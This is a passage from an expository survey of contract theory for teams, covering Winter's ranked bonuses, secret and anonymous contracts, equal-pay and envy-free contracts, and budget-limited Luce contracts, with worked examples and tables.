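The bonus a worker needs depends on how much that worker trusts the other. Someone who expects the other to work with probability q needs

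4/(1 + q).

A bonus of 2 is enough only for a worker who is certain that the other will work, while a bonus of 3 is enough for one who thinks the chance of that is at least one third.

The table gives the principal's average payoff if success is worth 10 to her.

| Bonuses | Equilibria in definite efforts | Principal's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | Both work, or both shirk | 6 or 1.5 |
| 3 and 3 | Both work, or both shirk | 4 or 1 |
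| 4 and 2 | Both work | 4 |
| 4 and 0 | One works | 3 |
| 0 and 0 | Neither works | 2.5 |
| 4 and 4 | Both work | 2 |

If the principal wants to be sure of the outcome, her best choice is to offer the workers unequal bonuses. If she had to offer both the same bonus and still wanted to be sure, she would do better to offer nothing and let them shirk.

### Ranking the workers

With n workers, the principal ranks them and pays each one enough to work even if everyone ranked later shirks. A worker with k others ranked earlier then gets

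v(k) = c/(αⁿ⁻ᵏ⁻¹·(1 − α)).

For three workers, with c = 1 and α = ½ as before, the bonuses are 8, 4 and 2. The first worker will work regardless of what the others do. The second can count on the first to work, and the third can count on both.

No cheaper set of bonuses makes everyone working the only equilibrium. If everyone shirking is not an equilibrium, some worker must be willing to work alone, which requires a bonus of at least v(0). If that worker working alone is not an equilibrium either, someone else must be willing to join, which requires a bonus of at least v(1). Repeating this step until everyone works gives the full list of ranked bonuses.

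The next table compares the total cost of three schemes. Only the first leaves shirking by everyone as an equilibrium.

| Workers | 2 each | Ranked bonuses | Equal bonuses, one equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| 3 | 6 | 14 | 24 |
| 5 | 10 | 62 | 160 |
| 10 | 20 | 2,046 | 10,240 |

The worker ranked first among ten gets 1,024 for an effort that costs 1. These sums show how much mistrust costs the principal in this model. If one person could do both tasks in the two-worker project, at a cost of 1 each, a single bonus of 2.67 would be enough.

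The bonuses rise this steeply because each worker's effort adds more to the probability of success when others work too. Winter also considers a general project that succeeds with probability p(k) when k workers work. The project has increasing returns if p(k + 1) − p(k), the contribution of one more worker, rises with k. He proves that every cheapest scheme pays each worker a different bonus if and only if the project has increasing returns.

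Equal bonuses are among the cheapest schemes when the last worker to join adds no more to the chance of success than any earlier one. If the two-worker project succeeded with probability ¼, ¾ and 1 when zero, one and two people worked, the first would add ½ and the second ¼. A bonus of 4 each would then be the cheapest way to make both work. There would be no other equilibrium, because a worker would be keener to work if the other shirked, when their own effort would matter more.

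Small differences between workers can decide who gets the largest bonus. Winter gives an example in which three workers have costs of 1, 1.00001 and 1.00002. The cheapest scheme is unique and pays them 8, 4.00004 and 2.00004. The principal multiplies each worker's cost by 8, 4 or 2, so she saves a little by applying the largest multiple to the lowest cost. If the first worker's cost rose to 1.00003, that worker would drop to last place and get about 2, losing three quarters of the bonus, while the principal's total bill would barely change.

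When the workers are identical, the principal would do just as well to draw lots to decide who comes first. Onuchic (2022), in *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination*, warns against reading such models as a case for treating people differently by race or gender.

### Earlier versions of the problem

Economists worried about unwanted equilibria before Winter's model. According to Glover's *Explicit and Implicit Incentives for Multiple Agents* (2012), Joel Demski and David Sappington, and separately Dilip Mookherjee, pointed out in 1984 that the best contracts for several risk-averse agents typically leave more than one equilibrium. If the agents prefer one of the others to the one the principal intends, she has to worry about tacit collusion, whereas Winter's workers would be glad to reach the equilibrium she wants.

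Demski and Sappington made obedience an agent's best choice whatever the others did, as the top-ranked worker's bonus does. Ma (1988), in *Unique Implementation of Incentive Contracts with Many Agents*, instead kept the optimal payment rules and added stages to the contract so that only the desired equilibrium remained. Ma showed that if the agents can see one another's actions, the principal can even reach the first best as the only equilibrium that survives at every stage of the game.

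Glover objects that many such schemes are too complicated to explain real institutions. Some need infinitely many possible messages even when there are only two facts to report. They also remove bad equilibria by creating situations where no reply is best, because an agent can always gain by going one step further. Glover's own alternative gives the agents a chance to confess, which is simpler but reaches the target only approximately. Winter leaves out messages and asks what it costs to make the desired equilibrium the only one using fixed bonuses.

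The method of winning agents over one at a time comes from Segal's work on contracts in which trade with one agent affects the others. There the principal can write the action itself into the contract. Suppose a customer who joins a new network alone loses 1, and two who join together gain 1 each. If the principal could count on both joining, she would charge each 1 and collect 2. To guarantee that both join, she can pay one customer 1 to join whatever the other does and then charge the other 1, which leaves her with nothing. Guaranteeing it on equal terms would cost her 2, because she would have to pay each customer 1.

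This is "divide and conquer". Segal found that the effect of forbidding it depends on whether agents become more or less eager to trade as others trade more. The network's customers and Winter's workers both become more eager. But Winter's principal can't see who worked, so she can only reward each worker for the team's success.

### Unequal workers with equal bonuses

If identical workers should get unequal bonuses, workers for whom equal bonuses are best must differ in some way. Hoffman, Kambhampati and Kaplan (2023) worked out how in *Pay Equality Among Heterogeneous Agents*. They keep Winter's model but let worker i complete the task with probability αᵢ when shirking. Worker i's productivity, mᵢ = 1 − αᵢ, is how much effort raises the chance of completing the task.

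The cheapest scheme that leaves one equilibrium ranks the workers from the most to the least productive. With two workers, the bonuses are

v₁ = c/(m₁·(1 − m₂)) and v₂ = c/m₂.

The first worker must be willing to work even if the second shirks, which multiplies the bonus by 1/(1 − m₂). The second is sure of the first, but has less influence on the result and so needs a larger bonus than an equally confident, more productive worker would. The two effects cancel when m₂ = m₁/(1 + m₁). With more workers, equal bonuses are optimal when

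mᵢ = mᵢ₋₁/(1 + mᵢ₋₁)

for every worker after the first. This is the same as saying that 1/m rises by exactly 1 from each worker to the next, as it does for productivities of ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on.

In Hoffman and colleagues' example, effort costs 1 and the two workers succeed with probability ½ and ⅔ when they shirk, so their productivities are ½ and ⅓. A bonus of 3 each is enough to make working the only equilibrium. If the second worker shirks, the first raises the chance that both succeed from ⅓ to ⅔ by working. If the first works, the second raises it from ⅔ to 1. Each increase is worth 1, which covers the cost of effort. A principal who accepted other equilibria alongside the good one would pay 2 and 3, so equal pay is optimal here only because the good equilibrium must be the only one.

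Wider gaps in productivity can therefore narrow the gap in pay, up to a point. The table again uses an effort cost of 1.

| Productivities | Bonus of the first worker | Bonus of the second worker |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 and 0.45 | 4.04 | 2.22 |
| 0.50 and 0.40 | 3.33 | 2.50 |
| 0.55 and 0.35 | 2.80 | 2.86 |
| 0.60 and 0.30 | 2.38 | 3.33 |

In the last row, the less productive worker earns more.

Hoffman and colleagues use the result to explain pay in the National Basketball Association. Players' salaries rise with their productivity, but bonuses for playoff success are the same for the whole team. Every member of the 2021-22 championship team got $371,233. They measured productivity with an index of the points a player adds compared with a replacement, and took the league median for each team's best player, second best, and so on down to the fifteenth. They then looked for the productivities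 closest to these medians that meet the equal-pay condition.

The best fit gives the top player a productivity of about 0.93. The condition then determines the other players' productivities, including 0.48 for the second player and 0.07 for the fifteenth. After a single rescaling, the predicted index falls from about 3.7 to 0.3, with a typical error of about 0.2.

The curve fits closely with only two free numbers, but this is weak evidence for the theory. The exercise assumed equal pay, so the fit shows only that a typical team's productivities are spread roughly as the theory requires. The theory requires an exact spread, yet real teams all share bonuses equally even though they differ from the median and from each other. The index also measures points, whereas the model is about the chance that a team fails when one player coasts. Taken literally, the fit implies that a team whose best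 player coasted would succeed only 7% of the time, even if everyone else worked.

### Can she count on the good equilibrium?

The case for ranked bonuses depends on how much the principal fears the bad equilibrium. In the two-worker project worth 10, bonuses of 2 each give her 6 in the good equilibrium and 1.5 in the bad one, while bonuses of 4 and 2 give her 4 for certain. A risk-neutral principal should choose equal bonuses if she thinks the workers will settle on the good equilibrium more than about 56% of the time. However, a bonus of exactly 2 persuades only a worker who is certain the other will work, so she would probably have to pay more.

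The principal need not rank workers who can talk to and trust each other. Winter showed that if groups of workers can change their plans together, the cheapest scheme under increasing returns pays everyone v(n − 1), which is 2 each in the example. Two workers who were both about to shirk would agree to work instead, because both would gain. Yuan (2026), in *Costless Coordination through Public Contracting*, remarks that this assumes a strongly cooperative workplace culture.

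Letting the workers see each other's effort also helps. Suppose the second worker chooses after watching the first. With a bonus of 2, the second will work only if the first did. Success is then certain if the first works and happens one time in four if the first doesn't, so a bonus of 1.33 is enough for the first. The total is 3.33, which is less than the cheapest scheme when both choose at once, even if that scheme is allowed to leave a bad equilibrium. The first worker now earns less than the second, because the first worker's effort also brings about the second's.

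A middle position between trust and the worst case is to assume that the agents settle where the potential is highest. Economists use this term for the function P(S), which helped to find an equilibrium in the hiring problem. For two workers with a bonus of b each, the potential is 1 − 2/b if both work and ¼ if both shirk, so any b above 2.67 is enough. The total of about 5.33 is less than the 6 for ranked bonuses, and the workers get equal pay.

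In the network example, by contrast, the principal could collect nothing in total even if customers played the equilibrium that maximises the game's potential, and divide and conquer already gives her that. Chan proves in *Weight-ranked divide-and-conquer contracts* that, for a large class of contracting problems, a scheme that ranks the agents is optimal under every assumption more pessimistic than potential maximisation. In these problems, ranked offers are therefore optimal even for some principals who do not expect the worst equilibrium. With hidden effort, a principal who is only moderately pessimistic has less reason to treat identical workers differently.

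The model also leaves out the possibility that a worker who gets half as much as a colleague for the same effort will resent it and slack. In *Treating Equals Unequally*, Goerg, Kube and Zultan (2010) ran laboratory experiments on teams, varying the reward scheme and how the members' efforts combined. They found that unequal rewards can raise productivity by making it easier for a team to coordinate, so resentment does not always cancel the benefit. The effect depended strongly on the production function. This fits the theory, in which unequal bonuses help only when a worker's effort matters more as others join in.

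### Secret bonuses

Ranked bonuses work only if the worker who gets 2 knows that the other gets 4. *Rank Uncertainty in Organizations* (Halac, Lipnowski and Rappoport, 2021) finds that if the principal can keep each worker's bonus secret from the others, paying identical workers unequally costs her more than paying them equally.

This follows from the formula 4/(1 + q), where q is the probability a worker assigns to the other working. A worker who is sure the other will shirk needs 4, and one who is sure the other will work needs 2, an average of 3. A worker who thinks the chances are even needs only 2.67. The principal therefore pays less when both workers are unsure than when one is confident and the other pessimistic.

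She can do this with numbered cards. She secretly draws a number from 1 to 10, gives a card with that number to a randomly chosen worker, and gives the other worker a card with the next number up. Each sees only their own card. A worker holding a 1 gets 4, a worker holding an 11 gets 2, and a worker holding any other number gets 2.67.

The holder of a 1 works in any case. The holder of a 2 knows that the other card is equally likely to be a 1 or a 3, and so expects the other to work at least half the time. That is enough to make the holder of a 2 work for a bonus of 2.67. The holder of a 3 can then count on anyone holding a 2 to work, and the same reasoning applies to each card up to 11. Both workers working is the only equilibrium, and the expected total is 5.4. With more cards, the principal can bring the total as close as she likes to 5.33, and both workers almost always get the same bonus.

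The saving grows quickly with the size of the team. If ten identical workers all think every ranking is equally likely, each needs a bonus of about 10, for a total of about 100, compared with 2,046 when bonuses are public.

Secrecy also keeps small differences in cost from causing large differences in pay. If one worker's effort costs 1 and the other's 1.21, the cheapest public bonuses are 4 and 2.42, so the worker with the lower cost earns far more. The best secret bonuses are 2.80 and 3.08. Halac and colleagues prove in general that the worker with the higher cost gets the larger bonus, while the one with the lower cost gets more per unit of cost. In this example, the principal would keep the workers uncertain about their rank unless one's cost was at least four times the other's.

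Halac and colleagues show that if workers can prove to one another what their contracts say, the scheme fails and the principal can do no better than with public bonuses. They suggest that this may be why many American employers forbid staff to discuss their pay. In this model, a rule that made all contracts public would lead the principal to pay identical workers unequally, contrary to a common argument for openness. If openness reduces pay gaps in practice, the gaps must have had some other cause, such as an employer's prejudice.

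The workers must also trust that the principal drew the cards as she described, since none of them can check. Yuan proposes a scheme with nothing hidden, in which worker 1 publicly chooses between two contracts, "collaborate" and "monopolize", before anyone works. In the two-worker example, "collaborate" could give each worker a bonus of 2.1, and "monopolize" could give worker 1 a bonus of 4.15 and worker 2 nothing.

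Worker 1 would net 1.075 by choosing to monopolize and working alone, but at most 1.05 by choosing to collaborate and then shirking. It therefore makes sense for worker 1 to choose collaboration only when planning to work, and worker 2, who sees the choice, can rely on this. Both then work and net 1.1 each. Total pay is 4.2, and the principal can bring it as close to 4 as she likes. For larger teams, Yuan ranks the workers to decide whose request to monopolize takes priority, and identical workers still get equal pay.

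This does not meet Winter's original requirement, because a bad Nash equilibrium remains. Worker 1 may monopolize for fear that both would shirk if worker 1 chose to collaborate. Yuan rules this out by assuming that no one uses a plan when another never does worse and sometimes does better, and that everyone reasons on that basis about everyone else. The argument also relies on worker 1 acting to avoid a loss of only 0.025 under these bonuses. Bonuses of 2.5 each, with 4.75 for monopolizing, raise that loss to 0.125. The total is then 5, still less than the 6 that ranked bonuses cost.

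## One pay rule for workers who differ: what a common contract costs

Hoffman and colleagues found groups of workers who differ but for whom equal bonuses are the principal's best choice. Most principals with different kinds of workers would rather pay them differently, but a pay scale, a law or not knowing which worker is which may force them to offer everyone the same terms. A common rule then costs the principal money because it gives some workers the wrong incentives and overpays those who would have accepted less.

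### One line for two unlike workers

Suppose two agents have linear contracts and independent results, and each agent's pay depends only on their own result. Effort a costs an agent ka²/2, where k is 1 for agent 1 and 2 for agent 2. As before, both agents have a risk aversion of 2, the noise has variance 1, refusing the contract is worth nothing to them, and each agent's best effort is α/k.

With personalised contracts, the best slopes are 1/3 for agent 1 and 1/5 for agent 2, and the principal earns 0.217 in total.

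If the principal has to give both agents the same slope α but can set their fixed pay separately, her payoff is 1.5α − 2.75α². The best slope is 0.273, which earns her 0.205. Agent 1 now works less than before, and agent 2 bears more risk than the extra effort is worth.

If the fixed pay also has to be the same, it must be high enough for agent 2 to sign. At a slope of α, agent 2 needs fixed pay of 0.75α² and agent 1 needs only 0.5α², so agent 1 receives a rent (pay above the minimum the agent would accept) of 0.25α². The principal's payoff falls to 1.5α − 3α². She cuts the slope to 0.25 to reduce the rent, and earns 0.188.

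She could recover some of this loss by letting each agent choose between two linear pay rules, one paying 0.0625 plus a third of the result and the other paying 0.021 plus a sixth. Agent 1 would choose the first and agent 2 the second, so she would not need to know which agent was which. This is not quite a common contract, because agents with equal results could earn different amounts.

| Terms | Slope for agent 1 | Slope for agent 2 | Agent 1's rent | Principal's payoff |
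|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 0.333 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.217 |
| Free choice of two lines | 0.333 | 0.167 | 0.007 | 0.208 |
| Same slope, separate fixed pay | 0.273 | 0.273 | 0 | 0.205 |
| One line for both | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.016 | 0.188 |

With one line for both agents, the principal loses about 13% of her payoff. If agent 2's k were above about 2.41, the principal would do better to offer a line that only agent 1 would accept.

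### Workers who are good at different things

A common contract need not be linear. In *Optimal Common Contract with Heterogeneous Agents* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2019), each agent picks one of several actions, and the principal, who can tell the action from the result, posts one payment for each action. An agent's pay depends only on their own action, so agents do not have to predict what the others will do. Each takes the action with the largest payment net of cost, breaking ties in the principal's favor.

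| | Worth to the principal | Cost to agent 1 | Cost to agent 2 | Best common payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 8 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Action 2 | 10 | 9 | 2 | 3 |

With personalised contracts, the principal would pay 5 to agent 1 for action 1 and 2 to agent 2 for action 2. She would earn 3 from agent 1 and 8 from agent 2, or 11 in total. But if both payments were open to both agents, agent 2 would switch to action 1 for a gain of 1. To prevent this, the principal has to raise the payment for action 2 from 2 to 3, which lowers her total to 10.

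The best personalised contracts are trivial to find in this model, because the principal only has to pay each agent the cost of their most profitable action. The best common contract is hard to find, because raising the payment for one action can draw agents away from others. Xiao and colleagues prove that deciding whether some list of payments reaches a given payoff is strongly NP-complete, meaning it stays hard even if all the numbers are small. They turn a logic puzzle into a contract problem by adding, for each true-or-false variable, an agent who can take either of two actions at the same cost. The principal does best to pay for exactly one of the two, and her choice stands for "true" or "false". She can reach a certain payoff only if the puzzle has a solution.

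The problem becomes easy if the agents can be ranked from weak to strong, and the stronger agent's cost advantage grows from each action to the next. This holds in the example, where agent 2's advantage is 1 for action 1 and 7 for action 2. It also holds for costs of the form ka²/2. Stronger agents then take higher actions, and if agent i of n, counting from the weakest, takes action j, the principal gains

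ρⱼ − cᵢⱼ − (n − i)·(cᵢⱼ − cᵢ₊₁,ⱼ),

where ρⱼ is the action's worth and cᵢⱼ its cost to agent i. The last term is the rent that this assignment creates for all the stronger agents. In the example, agent 1 brings in 8 − 5 − 1 = 2 and agent 2 brings in 10 − 2 = 8, which again gives 10.

An algorithm can then build the best assignment one action at a time in a number of steps proportional to n²m, where m is the number of actions. With 1,000 agents and 100 actions, that is about 100 million steps. If agents can produce any amount between 0 and 1, a method from Xiao and colleagues achieves a payoff within a factor of order log n of the best.

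### A payment for each success

*Anonymous Contracts* (Brüstle, Dütting and colleagues, 2026) makes outcomes random again. Agent i succeeds with probability qᵢ after working, at a cost of cᵢ, and never succeeds without working. The principal sees who succeeded, and each success is worth 1 to her. With personalised contracts, she pays agent i their cost per success, cᵢ/qᵢ, and keeps the whole surplus.

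An anonymous contract can depend on how many agents succeed, but not on their identities. If j agents succeed, each of them receives wⱼ, and the others get nothing.

Suppose two agents each succeed half the time when they work, at costs of 0.1 and 0.01. With personalised payments of 0.2 and 0.02 per success, the principal earns 0.4 + 0.49 = 0.89. A flat rate has to be 0.2 to make both work, so she earns 0.80 and the lower-cost agent gets a rent of 0.09. Making pay depend on the number of successes would not help her. Each agent has a colleague who succeeds half the time, so any such rule gives both the same expected pay per success.

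In general, the number of successes does matter, so each agent has to predict what the others will do. Brüstle and colleagues prove that every anonymous contract has an equilibrium in which each agent definitely works or definitely does not. They show that if agents switch one at a time, each to their own advantage, the same set of working agents never recurs, so the switching must stop.

A potential like the one in the hiring problem gives a shorter proof. For each group of workers, take the expected value of w₁ + … + w_T, where T is the number of successes, and subtract the group's effort costs. If one more worker joins and succeeds, T rises from t to t + 1 and the sum rises by wₜ₊₁, which is what that worker earns. The potential therefore changes by the worker's own gain, so a group with the highest potential is an equilibrium.

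There may be several equilibria, however. Suppose agent 1 succeeds 2% of the time at a cost of 0.01, agent 2 succeeds 99% of the time at a cost of 0.495, and the principal pays 0.5 to an agent who succeeds alone and nothing if both succeed. If agent 2 works, agent 1 stays idle, and the principal earns 0.495. But if agent 1 works, the small risk that both succeed is enough to keep agent 2 idle, and the principal earns 0.01. Brüstle and colleagues make the ratio between these earnings as large as they like by reducing agent 1's chance of success.

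A flat rate removes this risk. Each agent works if the rate covers their cost per success, whatever the others do, so apart from ties there is only one equilibrium. It also shortens the principal's search, because she can rank the agents by cost per success and compare only n rates, each just high enough to get one more agent to work.

Choosing a flat rate for n known agents is the same problem as choosing a single contract for one agent drawn at random from the n. The principal therefore loses as much by paying known agents the same rate as she would by not knowing which one she had hired.

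### How large the loss can be

Suppose 100 agents have the same chance of success q, and agent i's cost per success is 1 − 1/i. The first agent works for free, the second needs half the value of a success, and the hundredth needs 99% of it. To hire the first k agents, the principal pays 1 − 1/k per success and keeps 1/k. With k agents she earns k·q/k = q, whichever k she chooses. Personalised contracts would earn her

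q·(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100) = 5.19q,

so she keeps only 19% of the surplus. The sum grows like the logarithm of the number of agents.

Unequal chances of success can make the loss larger. In Brüstle and colleagues' worst example, each agent is twice as likely to succeed as the one before, and every agent adds the same small surplus. With ten agents, the flat rate that hires all of them must be just high enough that the agent most likely to succeed is willing to work, and the principal keeps about 20% of the surplus. No anonymous contract with limited liability lets the principal keep more than 40% in this example.

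In general, if Q is the ratio of the highest chance of success to the lowest, in some cases the best such contract earns the principal only a fraction of order 1/min(n, log Q) of the surplus. A flat rate nearly matches this limit. With it, the principal can always keep at least 1/(1 + ln(Qn)) of the surplus, and at least 1/n. For 100 agents whose chances differ by at most a factor of ten, the first guarantee is about one eighth.

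### When agents can owe money

Without limited liability, the principal can do much better, provided that no two agents have the same chance of success. Suppose the two agents with costs of 0.1 and 0.01 succeed with probabilities 0.5 and 0.6. The principal can charge an agent who succeeds alone 0.9, and pay each agent 0.933 if both succeed. Agent 1's colleague succeeds more often than agent 2's does, so agent 1 collects the 0.933 more often. Agent 1's expected pay per success is

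0.4·(−0.9) + 0.6·0.933 = 0.2,

and agent 2's is 0.5·(−0.9) + 0.5·0.933 = 0.017. Both amounts equal the agent's cost per success, so the principal takes the entire surplus of 0.99 with a single rule for both.

Brüstle and colleagues prove that this is possible for any number of agents, however close their chances are, but the payments must grow as the chances get closer. With chances of 0.5 and 0.51, an agent who succeeds alone pays 9, and if both succeed, each receives 9.04, although a success is worth only 1. Even a slightly risk-averse agent would want extra pay to accept this.

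The rule also has a second equilibrium in which nobody works, because an agent who works alone can only lose money. The agents gain nothing in the equilibrium the principal wants, so they have no reason to prefer it to the one in which nobody works. This way of taking the whole surplus therefore achieves only partial implementation.

If all the agents have the same chance of success, fines do not help, and the loss can still be of order log n. The groups that are hardest to pay alike therefore have widely spread chances of success under limited liability, but identical chances when fines are allowed.

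### Equal shares when the principal can choose the team

If the principal sees only whether a joint project succeeds, as in Holmström's team, a common share would also pay agents who stay idle, so she needs to choose a team. In *Equal-Pay Contracts*, Feldman, Gal-Tzur and colleagues (2026) let her choose whom to hire but require her to promise everyone she hires the same share. They point to civil services and universities, where fixed pay scales give large groups the same salary.

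They measure the loss by the price of equality, which is the principal's best payoff with personalised shares divided by her best payoff with equal shares. In the worst case it is of order log n/log log n. In the example that shows this, agent i adds 1/i to expected output and needs a share of 1/(2iHₙ) to be willing to work, where Hₙ = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n, so personalised shares add up to one half. With equal shares, everyone hired must get the largest share that any member of the team needs. The table gives her payoff in this example.

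| Agents available | Personalised shares | Equal shares | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.46 | 0.99 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2.59 | 1.30 | 2.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 7.20 | 1.96 | 3.7 |

With 100 agents available and equal shares, she hires only three.

Feldman and colleagues prove that the order of growth is the same for XOS rewards, even if each agent can choose among many actions. For subadditive rewards, the ratio can be of order √n or more.

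For additive rewards, the best equal-pay contract is easier to compute than the best personalised shares, which are NP-hard to find. The principal can try each agent's required share in turn and, for each team size, pick the most productive agents who would work for that share. In Xiao and colleagues' model, the common contract is the harder one to compute. For submodular rewards, a fast algorithm guarantees a constant fraction of the best equal-pay contract's value.

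Ding, Li and Sun (2026), in *Multi-Agent Non-Discriminatory Contracts*, studied the same question independently and asked how much the principal gains if pay may differ by a limited factor β. Suma, a British wholesale co-operative, pays everyone equally, while the co-operatives of the Mondragon group in Spain agree on ratios between 1:3 and 1:9. For two agents and submodular rewards, Ding and colleagues show that personalised shares earn her at most

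1 + 1/√(β + 1)

times as much. This is 1.71 for equal pay, 1.5 for a ratio of 1:3 and 1.32 for 1:9.

In larger groups, the principal has to allow wider pay gaps to get a good guarantee. With n agents, if the highest share may be up to √n times the lowest, she always keeps at least a third of her best payoff. For 100 agents, this means allowing the highest share to be up to ten times the lowest.

### Worst cases and ordinary ones

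A worst-case ratio bounds the loss from a common contract for a principal who knows nothing about her agents, but it does not estimate her likely loss. In the small examples with known costs, the loss was about 13% for one line, 9% in Xiao and colleagues' example and 10% for the flat rate.

The bounds are reached only when costs follow a particular pattern. In the ten-agent example with doubling chances of success, the agent who succeeds most often has a cost equal to 99.9% of the expected value of their work. Brüstle and colleagues prove that if no agent's cost per success exceeds a fraction α of what a success is worth, a flat rate keeps at least 1 − α of the surplus, however many agents there are. The principal pays a fraction α of the value of each success, and everyone works.

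The actual share is usually higher than this guarantee. The table assumes many agents with the same chance of success, whose costs per success are spread evenly over a range.

| Cost per success, when a success is worth 1 | Best flat rate | Surplus kept | Guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 0.2 | 89% | 80% |
| 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 | 67% | 50% |
| 0 to 1 | 0.5 | 50% | None |
| 0.8 to 1 | 0.9 | 50% | None |

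The loss does not grow with the number of agents in any of these rows. It can still be large, and losing half the surplus matters a lot when costs are close to the value of the work. A few unusual agents have little effect on the loss, however. One agent with a tiny chance of success makes Q enormous, but the loss is still at most of order log n if the agents with reasonable margins account for clearly more than half the surplus.

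The price of equality also compares the contracts at their best equilibria. "Worst case" therefore refers to the agents' costs and contributions. It does not cover the risk that the agents settle in a bad equilibrium, and that risk was the reason for Winter's unequal bonuses.

### Unequal pay that nobody envies

A principal who wants to avoid resentment may not need equal pay. Chen, Castiglioni and Li (2025), in *Fair Team Contracts*, call a set of shares fair if no team member envies another's contract. A member envies a teammate if swapping shares with them would leave the member better off, once everyone has reconsidered whether to work.

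Suppose agent 1 adds 0.3 to the chance of success at a cost of 0.1, and agent 2 adds 0.2 at a cost of 0.05. The smallest shares that make both work are 1/3 for agent 1 and 1/4 for agent 2. If they swapped shares, agent 1 would stop working and both would be worse off, so the unequal shares are fair.

For submodular rewards, the best fair contract sets a floor and pays each agent the larger of the floor and the share they need to work. In one case that reaches Ding and colleagues' bound of 1.71, agent 1 works for almost nothing and adds 0.414 to the chance of success, while agent 2 adds 0.586 and needs a share of 0.293. If they swapped shares, agent 2 would quit, and agent 1 would get 0.293 × 0.414 = 0.121 on average. Agent 1 therefore needs a share of at least 0.121 not to envy agent 2.

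| Rule | Share of agent 1 | Share of agent 2 | Principal's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised | Almost 0 | 0.293 | 0.707 |
| No envy | 0.121 | 0.293 | 0.586 |
| Equal shares | 0.293 | 0.293 | 0.414 |

Chen and colleagues prove that the best fair contract earns the principal at most about 1.445 times as much as the best equal-pay contract. A principal who cares about envy therefore gives up at most about 31% of what the best fair contract would earn by choosing the simpler equal-pay rule.

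Ruling out envy can cost the principal far more when agents do separate tasks. Castiglioni, Chen and Li (2025), in *Algorithmic Fair Contracts*, require every task to go to an agent who will work on it, and let each agent judge the others' contracts by their own costs and chances of success. Suppose there is one task, worth 1 if it succeeds. Agent 1 succeeds 90% of the time at a cost of 0.18, so they need a share of 0.2, which leaves the principal 0.72. Agent 2 succeeds 1% of the time at a cost of 0.001, so they would gain from any share above 0.1 and would envy agent 1's contract. The only envy-free solution is to give the task to agent 2 at a share of 0.1, which leaves the principal 0.009.

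Agent 2's envy is worth only 0.001, but preventing it costs the principal far more. If she could ignore envy that small, she would keep the whole 0.72. Castiglioni and colleagues prove that, in general, the loss from requiring exact envy-freeness is unbounded, but it becomes bounded if a small amount of envy is allowed.

They also point out that equal pay does not rule out envy. A delivery driver with a long, risky trip may envy a colleague who gets the same money for a short one.

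### A budget the principal cannot keep

In most of these models, a common contract is costly because it pays rents. This reason no longer applies if the principal gets no benefit from unspent money, as with a grant that she can spend only on rewards. Goel and Hann-Caruthers (2024) study this case in *Luce contracts*, with a budget too small to make anyone certain to succeed. Each agent chooses a probability of success, and higher probabilities cost more. They prove that the best contracts always divide the whole budget among the agents who succeed. A fixed rate per success, or a bonus paid only if all the agents succeed, can leave money unspent.

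Suppose the budget is 1, there are two agents, and a success probability of p costs agent i Cᵢp²/2, with both C₁ and C₂ above 1. An agent who succeeds alone gets everything. If both succeed, agent 1 gets a fraction λ and agent 2 the rest. Agent 1's best reaction is

p₁ = (1 − (1 − λ)·p₂)/C₁,

so agent 1 tries less hard if agent 2 is more likely to succeed. Agent 2's best reaction has the same form, with λ in place of 1 − λ. Solving the two together gives

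p₁ + p₂ = (C₁ + C₂ − 1)/(C₁C₂ − λ(1 − λ)).

The expected number of successes depends on λ only through λ(1 − λ) and is largest at λ = ½. A principal who values both agents' successes equally should therefore split the budget equally when both succeed, whatever their costs. With C₁ = 2 and C₂ = 4, the agents then succeed with probabilities 0.45 and 0.19, for an expected 0.645 successes. The expected number would be 0.625 if one agent always took the whole budget when both succeeded, and 0.375 if each agent got a fixed 0.5 per success.

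This is an anonymous contract, with w₁ = 1 and w₂ = ½, and it earns the principal as much as any personalised one. The agents' costs differ, but she has no use for the money she would save by paying one of them less. Personalised terms become worthwhile when she values one agent's success more than the other's. In the example, if a success by agent 1 is worth at least 2.25 times as much to her as one by agent 2, she should give agent 1 the whole budget whenever agent 1 succeeds.

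For larger groups, Goel and Hann-Caruthers show that the principal can always do best with a Luce contract, which ranks the agents, with ties allowed, and gives each a weight. The highest-ranked agents among those who succeed divide the budget in proportion to their weights. With n agents, the principal chooses only n − 1 numbers instead of a separate division for every possible set of successful agents. The result assumes that she can steer the agents to the equilibrium she prefers. Goel and Hann-Caruthers leave open whether equal weights remain best for more than two unlike agents.
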